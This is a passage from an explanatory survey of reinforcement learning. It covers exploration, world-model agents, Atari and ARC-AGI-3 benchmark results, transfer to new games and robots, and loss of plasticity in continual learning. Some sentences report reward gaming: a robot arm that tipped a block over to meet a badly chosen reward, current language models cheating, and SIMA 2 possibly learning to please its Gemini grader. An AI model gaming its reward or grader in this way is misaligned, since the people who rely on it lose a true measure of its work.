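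The usual test is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must cross a room full of hazards to reach a key before scoring at all. DQN scored zero. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind added a bonus based on estimated visit counts, and their agent reached 15 rooms, compared with two without it. In 2018, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI gave one network fixed random weights and trained another to predict its output for each screen. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks with repetition, so they used it as the bonus. Their agent averaged about 8,000 points, more than the average human player.

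Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues at Uber published in 2019, goes beyond rewarding novelty by keeping an archive of states to return to. It shrinks each screen to a coarse picture and stores each distinct picture with a way to reach it. The program picks an entry, preferring those it has rarely visited, puts the game back into that state, explores at random from there, and adds anything new to the archive. A network then learns to reproduce the best routes reliably.

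The 20-step problem shows why returning helps so much. If a wrong choice ends the attempt and the agent can always restart from the furthest point it has reached, it needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in all, instead of a million. On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, about four times the previous record, and over 650,000 when people told it which features of the screen mattered. But it returned to earlier points by reloading saved states of the game. A robot can't reload a saved state of the real world, so it would have to learn to get back by itself, as a later version of Go-Explore did in games.

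Irpan complained in 2018 that no exploration bonus worked consistently across environments. That is still true, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls exploration "still strikingly far from solved". The problem mostly doesn't arise with language models, because a base model already produces some right answers.

### Options

An option is an action that lasts several steps, such as "go to the door". Sutton, Precup and Singh defined it in 1999 by the states where it can start, the policy it follows, and a rule for when it ends. An agent can learn the value of an option much as it learns the value of an action. If the option runs for k steps and ends in state s′, the Q-learning target is

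y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)

where the maximum is over the options o′ available next. The agent makes fewer decisions, so each reward has fewer of them to explain.

Suppose the agent in the 20-step problem has two five-step options at each stage, one of which is right. It then makes four choices instead of 20 and needs 16 attempts on average. This works only because something has already ruled out the other 30 five-step sequences. With all 32 available, the agent again needs 32⁴ attempts, or about a million. The difficulty is therefore finding good options. Methods that learn options from reward alone tend to end up with options that last a single step, or with one option that does everything. People still often supply the subgoals by hand.

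### Practice inside a learned model

Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1991, learns more from each real step. The agent acts, makes an ordinary Q-learning update, and records in a model which reward and next state followed. It then makes several more updates on steps the model generates. In a small maze in Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent with 50 such updates per real step needed about three episodes to find a near-optimal route, and an agent without them needed about 25. When the model is only a table of past steps, it serves much the same purpose as DQN's replay memory. A neural network used as the model can also predict the results of actions the agent has not yet tried in a given situation.

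MuZero uses its learned model for search. One network turns the observation into an internal state, another predicts the reward and the next internal state for each action, and a third predicts the policy and the value. Search then works as in AlphaZero, with these predictions in place of the rules. Training corrects only the predicted rewards, values and policies, so the model can ignore anything on the screen that does not affect them, but it also has little information to learn from. EfficientZero, a later program based on MuZero, also trains its model to predict the internal state that the next frame will produce, which gives it something to learn from at every step.

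An agent can also do its trial and error inside a world model. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that such an agent learns its policy inside the model and uses real interaction only to train it. The Dreamer programs are the best-known examples. The first, in 2019, learned to control simulated robots from images, and DreamerV2 reached human level on Atari the following year.

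*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent whose world model compresses each observation and learns to predict the next compressed state, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. To practise, the agent starts from a remembered situation. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the result, and they repeat this for 16 steps. The critic estimates the return beyond that point, and a policy gradient updates the actor. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the real environment and adding to its memory.

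Short imagined episodes limit the damage from wrong predictions. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, 16 steps in a row are right 85% of the time, but 1,000 steps almost never are.

Hafner and colleagues stopped various signals from shaping the model and found that DreamerV3 depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on predicting rewards and values. This fits the argument about information, because an image contains far more to predict than a reward does.

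Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. To do this, a player has to obtain 12 items in sequence. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps. At 20 steps per second, that is nearly 1,400 hours of play, whereas an experienced person takes about 20 minutes.

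The latest version, Dreamer 4, learned the same task without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a model with 2 billion weights on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first imitated the players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated policy. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model made the iron pickaxe in 11%.

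The team also tested the model by having a person play inside it. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. People also divided the task of getting a diamond into steps and prompted the agent with each one in turn, so the agent did not work out the steps itself.

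### Atari in two hours

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play per game. Scores in the table below are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. Most of the figures come from *EfficientZero V2* (2024), and the last row comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

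| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.443 | 0.144 |
| MuZero | 2019 | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| SPR | 2021 | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.945 | 1.090 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.120 | 0.490 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.247 | 0.917 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.428 | 1.286 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 1.799 | 1.045 |

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, reports that DQN needed 500 times as much data to reach a mean score of 2.20 and a median of 0.959. EfficientZero V2 has the highest mean and median in the table, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) called it the state of the art a year later. Chen and colleagues report the best average over the middle half of results, 1.070, but did not compare their agent with either version of EfficientZero.

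BBF and Chen and colleagues' agent save data without a world model, by learning more from each step. DQN makes one update for every four steps, while the best-performing version of BBF makes eight updates per step. BBF also uses a much larger network, predicts its own future internal states, and periodically resets part of the network. Such reuse of data has a limit, since Chen and colleagues found that eight updates per step were worse than fewer in some of the games they tested.

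This saves play but takes more computation. DIAMOND, an agent with an especially detailed world model, needs 75 hours on a consumer graphics card to learn Breakout from its two hours of play. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) averaged the estimates of five BBF networks. This raised the average over the middle half of results from 0.84 to 0.96 but took eight times the computation. A single network about the size of all five combined needed 14 times as much computation as BBF and scored only 0.72.

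The benchmark also leaves out the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that none of its 26 games needs advanced exploration or memory. Even so, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in only 15 of them. It scored zero in Freeway, and in Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 100 points while the human player scored 69,571.

### What is left of the 2018 critique?

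Irpan's best-known complaint, that reinforcement learning needs too much data, now applies much less to Atari. Rainbow needed 18 million frames to reach the human median, and EfficientZero V2 passed it with 400,000, although on fewer and easier games. Irpan also complained that other methods usually got better results. Boston Dynamics' robots, for example, walked well without reinforcement learning. This second complaint is out of date for walking robots, which researchers can now train with reinforcement learning in minutes of simulation, and for much of mathematics and programming.

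The complaints about reward have held up better. Irpan described a robot arm that was meant to lift a block but was rewarded for the height of the block's bottom face, so it tipped the block over. The same problem appears when current language models cheat. But Irpan thought poor exploration caused failure more often than a badly chosen reward did. In one run, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for moving forward learned to travel on its back. It had probably found early on that falling forward earned more than standing still, and by the time it could do a flip, learning to run would have meant starting over. This can still happen to any agent that learns only from what its current policy does.

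### Bits per token in language models

Language models have renewed concern about how little information a reward carries, because their attempts are so long. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model learns at most about 3 bits per token late in its training on text, but less than 1 bit from an entire 10,000-token answer in reinforcement learning. An attempt at a task that takes a person an hour and a half may run to a million tokens.

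These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord accepts that the comparison may matter less than it seems. Partial scores can carry more than one bit, and much of what a model learns from web text is of little use.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that reinforcement learning sometimes improves a language model noticeably within ten steps, which should be impossible if only the number of bits mattered. It speculates that this happens because every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text does not. A few bits are enough if the base model is already close to what the task needs, but not if it has to learn a language from scratch.

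Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers, each controlling the strength of a fixed, random change to the network. Reinforcement learning on these 13 numbers raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1. Training all the weights raised it to 55.2, so training the 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of that gain.

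Training 13 parameters by reinforcement learning gave 91% accuracy on the easy benchmark GSM8K, compared with 83% for imitating written solutions. Morris and colleagues report the untrained model's accuracy as both 76% and 88.2%, so the size of the gain is unclear. They suggest that a model trained by imitation has to store irrelevant details of the solutions along with the useful parts, while a reward singles out what matters. The 13 parameters take up only 26 bytes, which cannot hold much new mathematics. The model must therefore already have had most of the ability that training brought out, which also supports the case for sharpening.

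*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* (2025), also by Ord, compares the gains from using more computation in training and in answering. In OpenAI's published charts, a model's accuracy on AIME problems rises from about 20% to 80% if it uses 100 times as much computation to answer. The same gain from reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 times as much training computation. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about 30 percentage points when the computation is used for answering, and about 15 when it is used for training.

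Developers could afford such increases because they had spent almost nothing on reinforcement learning at first. In November 2025, Ord expected this to end after another tenfold or hundredfold increase, once reinforcement learning cost more than training on text. Ten months later, DeepSeek was still reporting steady gains from this kind of training. It credited them to better and more varied tasks, which Ord's rule does not take into account. The rule is a rough guide at best because it is based on a few charts from one company.

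Developers may not need models that learn as efficiently as people. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. But a company pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. This works for common office tasks, which models can practise in bulk. It works less well for robots, which remain limited even after millions of hours of demonstrations. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours.

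### Learning from words as well as scores

An agent can learn from a failed test only that its program was wrong, while an error message may also identify the faulty line. Several recent methods try to use such text. In one common design, the same model serves as both teacher and student. Both roles receive the problem, but only the teacher receives written feedback. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. If the student gave "check" a 10% chance at some point and the teacher, with the feedback, gives it 40%, the student becomes more likely to check its work there.

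*SRPO* (2026) argues that an answer of T tokens then provides on the order of T bits of feedback instead of one. It also says that such methods match ordinary reinforcement learning with 10 to 100 times fewer training steps.

*Self-Improving Large Language Models via Progressive Experience Evolution* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller advantage in final accuracy. In this method, a model reviews its own attempts at mathematics problems and writes general lessons from its successes and failures. A lesson is kept only if it improves the model's results on a separate set of problems. The model then learns from a teacher that is given the lessons, and is afterwards trained with GRPO. On models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, this beat GRPO alone by an average of 1.16% for the same number of attempts and training steps. After learning from the lessons, the model less often got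 all eight attempts at a problem wrong, so GRPO had more groups of attempts to learn from.

The modest gain is unsurprising because the lessons come only from the model's own attempts and whether they passed or failed. A compiler's error message or an expert's comment could provide information the model lacked.

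## Do skills learned in one setting carry over to another?

Practice in one setting often doesn't prepare an agent for another. An agent can master its training environment and then fail when the walls are in different places. Better transfer would help a great deal because learning from reward takes so much practice.

Training strengthens whatever earned reward, and a rule that earns reward in one environment may be useless in another, as with the agent that learned to run to the right instead of towards the coin. If a game has a single level that always starts the same way, an agent can win as reliably by memorising 200 button presses as by learning how walls and enemies work, and it earns the same reward either way. Supervised networks memorise too, but their designers routinely test them on new data, whereas for years researchers tested game-playing agents on the games used to train them.

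The difficulty of transfer depends on what changes. The agent may face a new instance of a known task, such as another level of the same game. It may face a new task in a known world, where the controls and objects are the same but the goal or some of the rules differ. Or the whole world may be new, including how things look and behave.

### New levels of a familiar game

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels, varying the layout, artwork and starting positions. The team trained PPO agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of a game, always for 200 million steps, and then tested them on new levels.

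Agents trained on few levels scored much higher on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to score as well on new levels as on the training levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. This is odd because in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to an accidental curriculum, in which some levels prepare the agent for others.

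In another experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order and started again from the first whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had "learned almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". Atari games resemble the fixed order because the agent sees nearly the same screens each time it plays. A high Atari score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could play a new level.

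Larger networks generalised better, and a small network like DQN's almost completely failed to learn. The usual test now allows 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version, and *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that methods like PPO still show a significant gap between performance on training levels and new ones in all 16 games. More levels would help, and a program can generate them easily, but an agent trained on even 10,000 levels of one game learns only that game.

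### New tasks in a familiar world

DeepMind built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, to vary the task as well as the level. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a game, a world to play it in, and any other players. The second version, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, added rules about objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. Some of the rules are hidden, so the player has to find them by experiment.

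In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used this world to train the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. During training, AdA gets one to six trials at each task, and each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory until it moves on to another task.

Training an agent on many tasks, with several trials at each, teaches it to adapt to new ones. Suppose that one of four pairs of objects produces the object the agent needs, and that trying a wrong pair spoils the trial. The right pair differs from task to task, so the network cannot store the answer in its weights. Over four trials, an agent that ignores its earlier trials succeeds once on average, while an agent that rules out failed pairs and repeats the one that worked succeeds 2.5 times. Reinforcement learning therefore favours experimenting and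 remembering. After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts through its memory alone. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

AdA trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play, on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Most random tasks were too hard or too easy for it to learn anything from, so a program selected the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most left to learn. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse.

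The team then tested AdA on 1,000 tasks that it had not trained on. With more trials, it improved on over 80% of them, and it was still improving at 13 trials, although it had never had more than six in training. On 30 further tasks that people had designed, AdA improved about as fast as human players did. (The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.)

When the team cut the pool of training tasks from 25 billion to 200 million, AdA's scores fell, especially on the tasks where it was weakest. AdA also failed at a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in XLand. The results are good evidence that an agent can learn to adapt without any human text, but all the test tasks used XLand's objects, controls and kinds of goal.

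### New games with familiar ideas

The SIMA Team (2025) tested SIMA 2, a version of Google's Gemini model, in games it had never played. The agent receives an instruction and the images on the screen, and operates the keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Its training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

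The test games were Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks from 26 of the 50 types the team tried, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1. The team also recruited people who had played neither game. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team describes SIMA 2 as approaching this level. But the time limits were short, and people learned to play a game within two or three tasks, so comparing first attempts favors the agent.

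SIMA 2 could also practise in a new game, ASKA, without human help. One Gemini model set it tasks, another scored videos of its attempts out of 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. On a fixed set of tasks, it got passing scores on fewer than a quarter at first and on all of them by the end. Because Gemini gave those scores, some of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini scores highly rather than from playing better. But the agent also got much further in the game, and built a shelter within an hour.

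Minecraft and ASKA both resemble real settings where people gather wood and light fires, so a model trained on text about wood and fires starts with knowledge useful in both games.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, removes most of that head start. Each game is a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and is never told the objective (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder puzzles. The foundation has made 25 games public and keeps another 110 private for its own tests and its competition.

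The score rewards efficiency as well as success. For a game with L levels, *Schema* (2026) gives it as

score = min( Σ l, Σ l × min(1.15, (h/a)²) ) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

Both sums run over the levels l that the agent completed. For each level, h is the number of actions a first-time human player needed, and a is the number the agent took. Suppose an agent playing a three-level game matches the human on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second, and fails the third. The first sum is 1 + 2 = 3 and the second is 1 + 2 × ¼ = 1.5, so the score is 1.5/6, or 25%. An agent can finish many levels and still score badly if it takes many more actions than the human.

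The best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Two months later the benchmark had nearly fallen. The later figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
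|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from these two changes. An agent that loses its reasoning from five moves earlier is in much the same position as AdA would be without its memory.

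Some teams designed a procedure for the model to follow. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. They reported a score of about 99% on the public games, although they reran the games that went badly with a stronger model and kept the better score. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games by itself and 85.1% inside an agent system, though the budgets differed. In such cases, part of the skill at handling new worlds came from the people who designed the system.

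GPT-6 Astra needed much less of this help. ARC Prize found that it wrote down a game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. No weights change during these tests. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller open model that works similarly. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running offline on one graphics card.

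Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works. The test games were unpublished, but a developer can build thousands of similar puzzles and train on them, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did. If it did, a new ARC-AGI-3 game would be more like a new task in a known world. Even so, a jump from under 8% to nearly 100% in two months is hard to reconcile with the view that such models can only handle what they have seen before.

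### From a simulator to a real robot

Robots trained in a simulator face different conditions in the real world. Simulated practice is fast and breaks nothing, but a simulator always gets some details wrong, such as friction or the delay before a motor responds, and the agent may learn to depend on those errors.

In 2018 OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation with a five-fingered hand, and then ran the policy on a real hand. The team randomised the simulator so that each training episode had different friction, motor strengths, and block size and weight, as well as noisy sensors and delayed actions. A policy that works under all these variations may also work in the real world, as if it were one more variation.

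OpenAI counted how many turns in a row the real hand completed, up to a limit of 50. With full randomisation, the median over ten trials was 13. The median fell to 2 when the team left the physical properties fixed, and to 0 with no randomisation. Full randomisation required more practice, about 100 years of simulated experience instead of three. Policies with memory also did much better on the real hand than those without, probably because they could work out the properties of this particular hand and block as they went along, as AdA does with hidden rules.

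People had to decide what to vary and by how much. In 2019 OpenAI partly automated this with a program that widened the ranges as the policy improved, and its robot hand learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The hand finished the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. The rough ground and random pushes in Seo and colleagues' humanoid training serve the same purpose as OpenAI's randomisation.

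### Two routes to generality

One way to build a general agent is to widen the range of training environments until it covers most new settings. The best evidence for this approach is AdA, which learned from reward in a simulated world called XLand, without human text or recordings, to adapt about as fast as people do. The robot hand shows that the range doesn't have to include an exact copy of reality. But people wrote the program that generates XLand's tasks, chose its objects, and defined the language for stating goals. AdA's failure with the tool suggests that an agent's abilities depend closely on such choices.

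The other route starts from a model pretrained on text, images and video, which already contains knowledge that no designer would have time to build into a simulator. SIMA 2 could find a campfire in ASKA although it had never seen one drawn in that style. SIMA 1, which learned its language from scratch, struggled. SIMA 2 also had more kinds of training, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence, since every model near the top of the table began by learning from human data.

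Pretraining alone does not prepare a model to act well in real time. The SIMA Team tried ordinary Gemini models on the environments in which SIMA 2 had trained. Even after the team had worked on the prompts, the small model that SIMA 2 is based on succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. To train SIMA 2, people had to record and label a large amount of play, suggest tasks, and write programs to check the results. The training also lowered the small model's scores, by about 15% on AIME problems and about 20% on hard science questions. Training on mathematics has similarly mixed effects on other subjects.

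The strongest agents now combine pretraining with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both for the model's abilities, without separating their effects. Language model agents generally improve as developers train them in more environments.

A pretrained model can even supply the environments. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a realistic scene from a description and updates it as the agent moves. SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3's city scenes, with Gemini scoring its attempts, and then did better on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, such as a red mushroom. If this works for harder tasks, designers will no longer have to build each world by hand, but they will still have to define success in each one. For SIMA 2, the SIMA Team wrote the scoring instructions and adjusted them until Gemini's scores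 agreed with human preferences.

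## Can an agent keep learning after it is deployed?

Most agents stop learning once they are deployed. Developers train a language model, freeze its weights and release it, so later conversations don't change the network. If an assistant spends Monday working out how a company's billing software behaves, it has to start again on Tuesday, unless it kept notes or the conversation still fits in its context (the text a model can take in at once). Silver and Sutton's "era of experience" depends on agents that keep getting better at such a job for months or years.

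Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, explain why developers don't just keep training a network after deployment. New data usually affect a trained network either too much or too little. Developers commonly discard the network instead and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

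### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting happens because skills share weights. For example, suppose a tiny network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its first task is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), which it does when both weights are 0.5. Its second task is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Training on the second task alone lowers w₁ to 0, and the output for the first task falls to 0.5. Training on both tasks together finds weights of 0 and 1, which solve both, so the network forgets the first task only because the old examples are missing.

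Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. It can occur even when forgetting is not a concern, and keeping the old data does not necessarily prevent it.

Dohare and colleagues tested plasticity separately using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, such as stop signs and school buses. For each pair, it went through 1,200 training images 250 times, then classified 200 new ones. The team never tested it on earlier pairs, and later pairs were no harder than early ones, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

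On early pairs, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The choice of network and settings affected when the decline began, but the decline was severe across a wide range of them.

In a second test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, with all the old images still in its training data. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images, so the earlier training helped. After 40 kinds it began to do worse than the network trained from scratch, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

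### The ant that stopped walking

The third test used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards. Every 2 million steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changed. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

PPO also failed when friction stayed the same. The ant's reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. A reinforcement learning agent's data change whenever its policy changes, so it faces a continual learning problem even when its environment stays the same.

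Most units in the ant's network had become dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If this happens for every input, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, and training stops changing them. In a test that needed less computation, using scrambled images of digits, up to 25% of units died in this way over 800 tasks. With Adam, the usual optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, the share levelled off at around 60%. The networks' weights also grew, which tends to slow learning, and their units became more alike.

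### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues reasoned that a network at its 2,000th task differs from the same network at its first only in its weights. The initial weights are small, random and varied, and long training depletes that variety. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, adds a step to backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradients for a network's weights. The added step continually restores a little variety by replacing units that contribute least.

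It measures a unit's contribution with a running average called utility:

u ← ηu + (1 − η)|h| Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, the sum runs over its outgoing weights w, and η is 0.99. If a unit outputs 0.5 and its outgoing weights are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1, its current contribution is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A utility of 0.30 would then rise to 0.3005.

For each training example or batch, the algorithm does the following:

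1. It takes an ordinary gradient step.
2. In each hidden layer, it adds 1 to every unit's age and updates its utility.
3. It counts the units older than a set age, m, multiplies that number by a small replacement rate, ρ, and adds the result to the layer's running total.
4. When the total passes 1, it picks the least useful of those older units. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, age and utility to zero, and subtracts 1 from the total.

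In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 steps. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not affect the network's output at first. Its utility also starts at zero, so the algorithm would soon replace it without a minimum age for replacement. Gradient descent then determines whether the unit becomes useful.

Continual backpropagation gave the best results on the ImageNet pairs and removed the 5% deficit in the second test. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps at constant friction. The penalty alone, a much older technique, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet pairs.

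Replacing whole units can also cause problems. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) instead move each weight only part of the way towards a new random value, and move the weights of less useful units further. They ran a version of the ant test for 400 million steps, with 15 runs per method, and theirs was the only method with no collapsed runs.

### Larger language models lose plasticity later

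These networks were small, and few of them processed language. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), a paper from the AI company Zyphra, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the sequence, starting with new English text.

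After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its prediction error fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time.

All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle, while the model with 83 million weights began to decline only after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% at first, probably because the other languages helped. The decline was much milder than the ant's, and differences between languages often hid it.

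The team fitted a law for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. With the unrounded exponent, 0.8269, it gives:

| Weights | Blocks before decline | Tokens before decline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4.5 | 23 billion |
| 314 million | 138 | 690 billion |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion |
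| 100 billion | 16,200 | 81 trillion |

A network with ten times as many weights starts to decline only 6.7 times later. If a developer increases the training text in proportion to the network, a larger network therefore starts to decline after a smaller fraction of its training. The last three rows are extrapolations, and the law fits two of the eight models poorly. Still, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point to earlier work in which models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, which is close to the law's prediction.

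Dormant units explain only part of this. Over 95% of the units in one layer of the model with 53 million weights went dormant, but in the model with 12 million weights, dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse.

### Does it matter if the world changes slowly?

Most tests of plasticity switch abruptly from one task to the next. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that this exaggerates the loss of plasticity, because real change is often gradual. For example, "sick" came to mean "cool" while people still used it to mean "ill".

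In one of Liu and Mou's tests, a network memorised random labels for images of digits, then repeatedly had to memorise new ones. When the labels changed abruptly, its accuracy fell from 100% to chance level after 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, and with two large steps the result was in between. They explain that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so gradient descent can follow them, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution.

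Gradual change probably reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and one of them still showed slight losses. Dohare and colleagues found plasticity loss in a tiny network whose inputs changed one bit at a time. Three of the Zyphra models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, though the largest of the three lost it more slowly than with abrupt changes. A robot moved from a warehouse to a street would still face an abrupt change.

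### Learning from each step

An agent that learns for years cannot store all its experience for replay, so some researchers want it to learn from each step as it happens. It is hard for the agent to learn quickly from one step without overwriting what it already knows.

Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split the value function in two:

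Q(s, a) = Q_P(s, a) + Q_T(s, a)

The transient part, Q_T, learns from the temporal-difference error at every step. The permanent part, Q_P, moves slowly towards the sum Q_P + Q_T, and the transient part then shrinks or resets. If the permanent value of the usual route to work is 10 and a road closure reduces the route's value to 4, the transient part can quickly learn a correction of −6. When the road reopens, the agent can drop the correction and still have a high permanent value for the route.

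In a small test where the rewards changed every 50 episodes, the agent adjusted within five episodes. The designers had helped by giving the transient part a feature tied to the reward. The method also outperformed competing methods on Craftax, the dungeon game. It still needs some stored data, because the permanent part learns from samples of recent experience.

### The big world hypothesis

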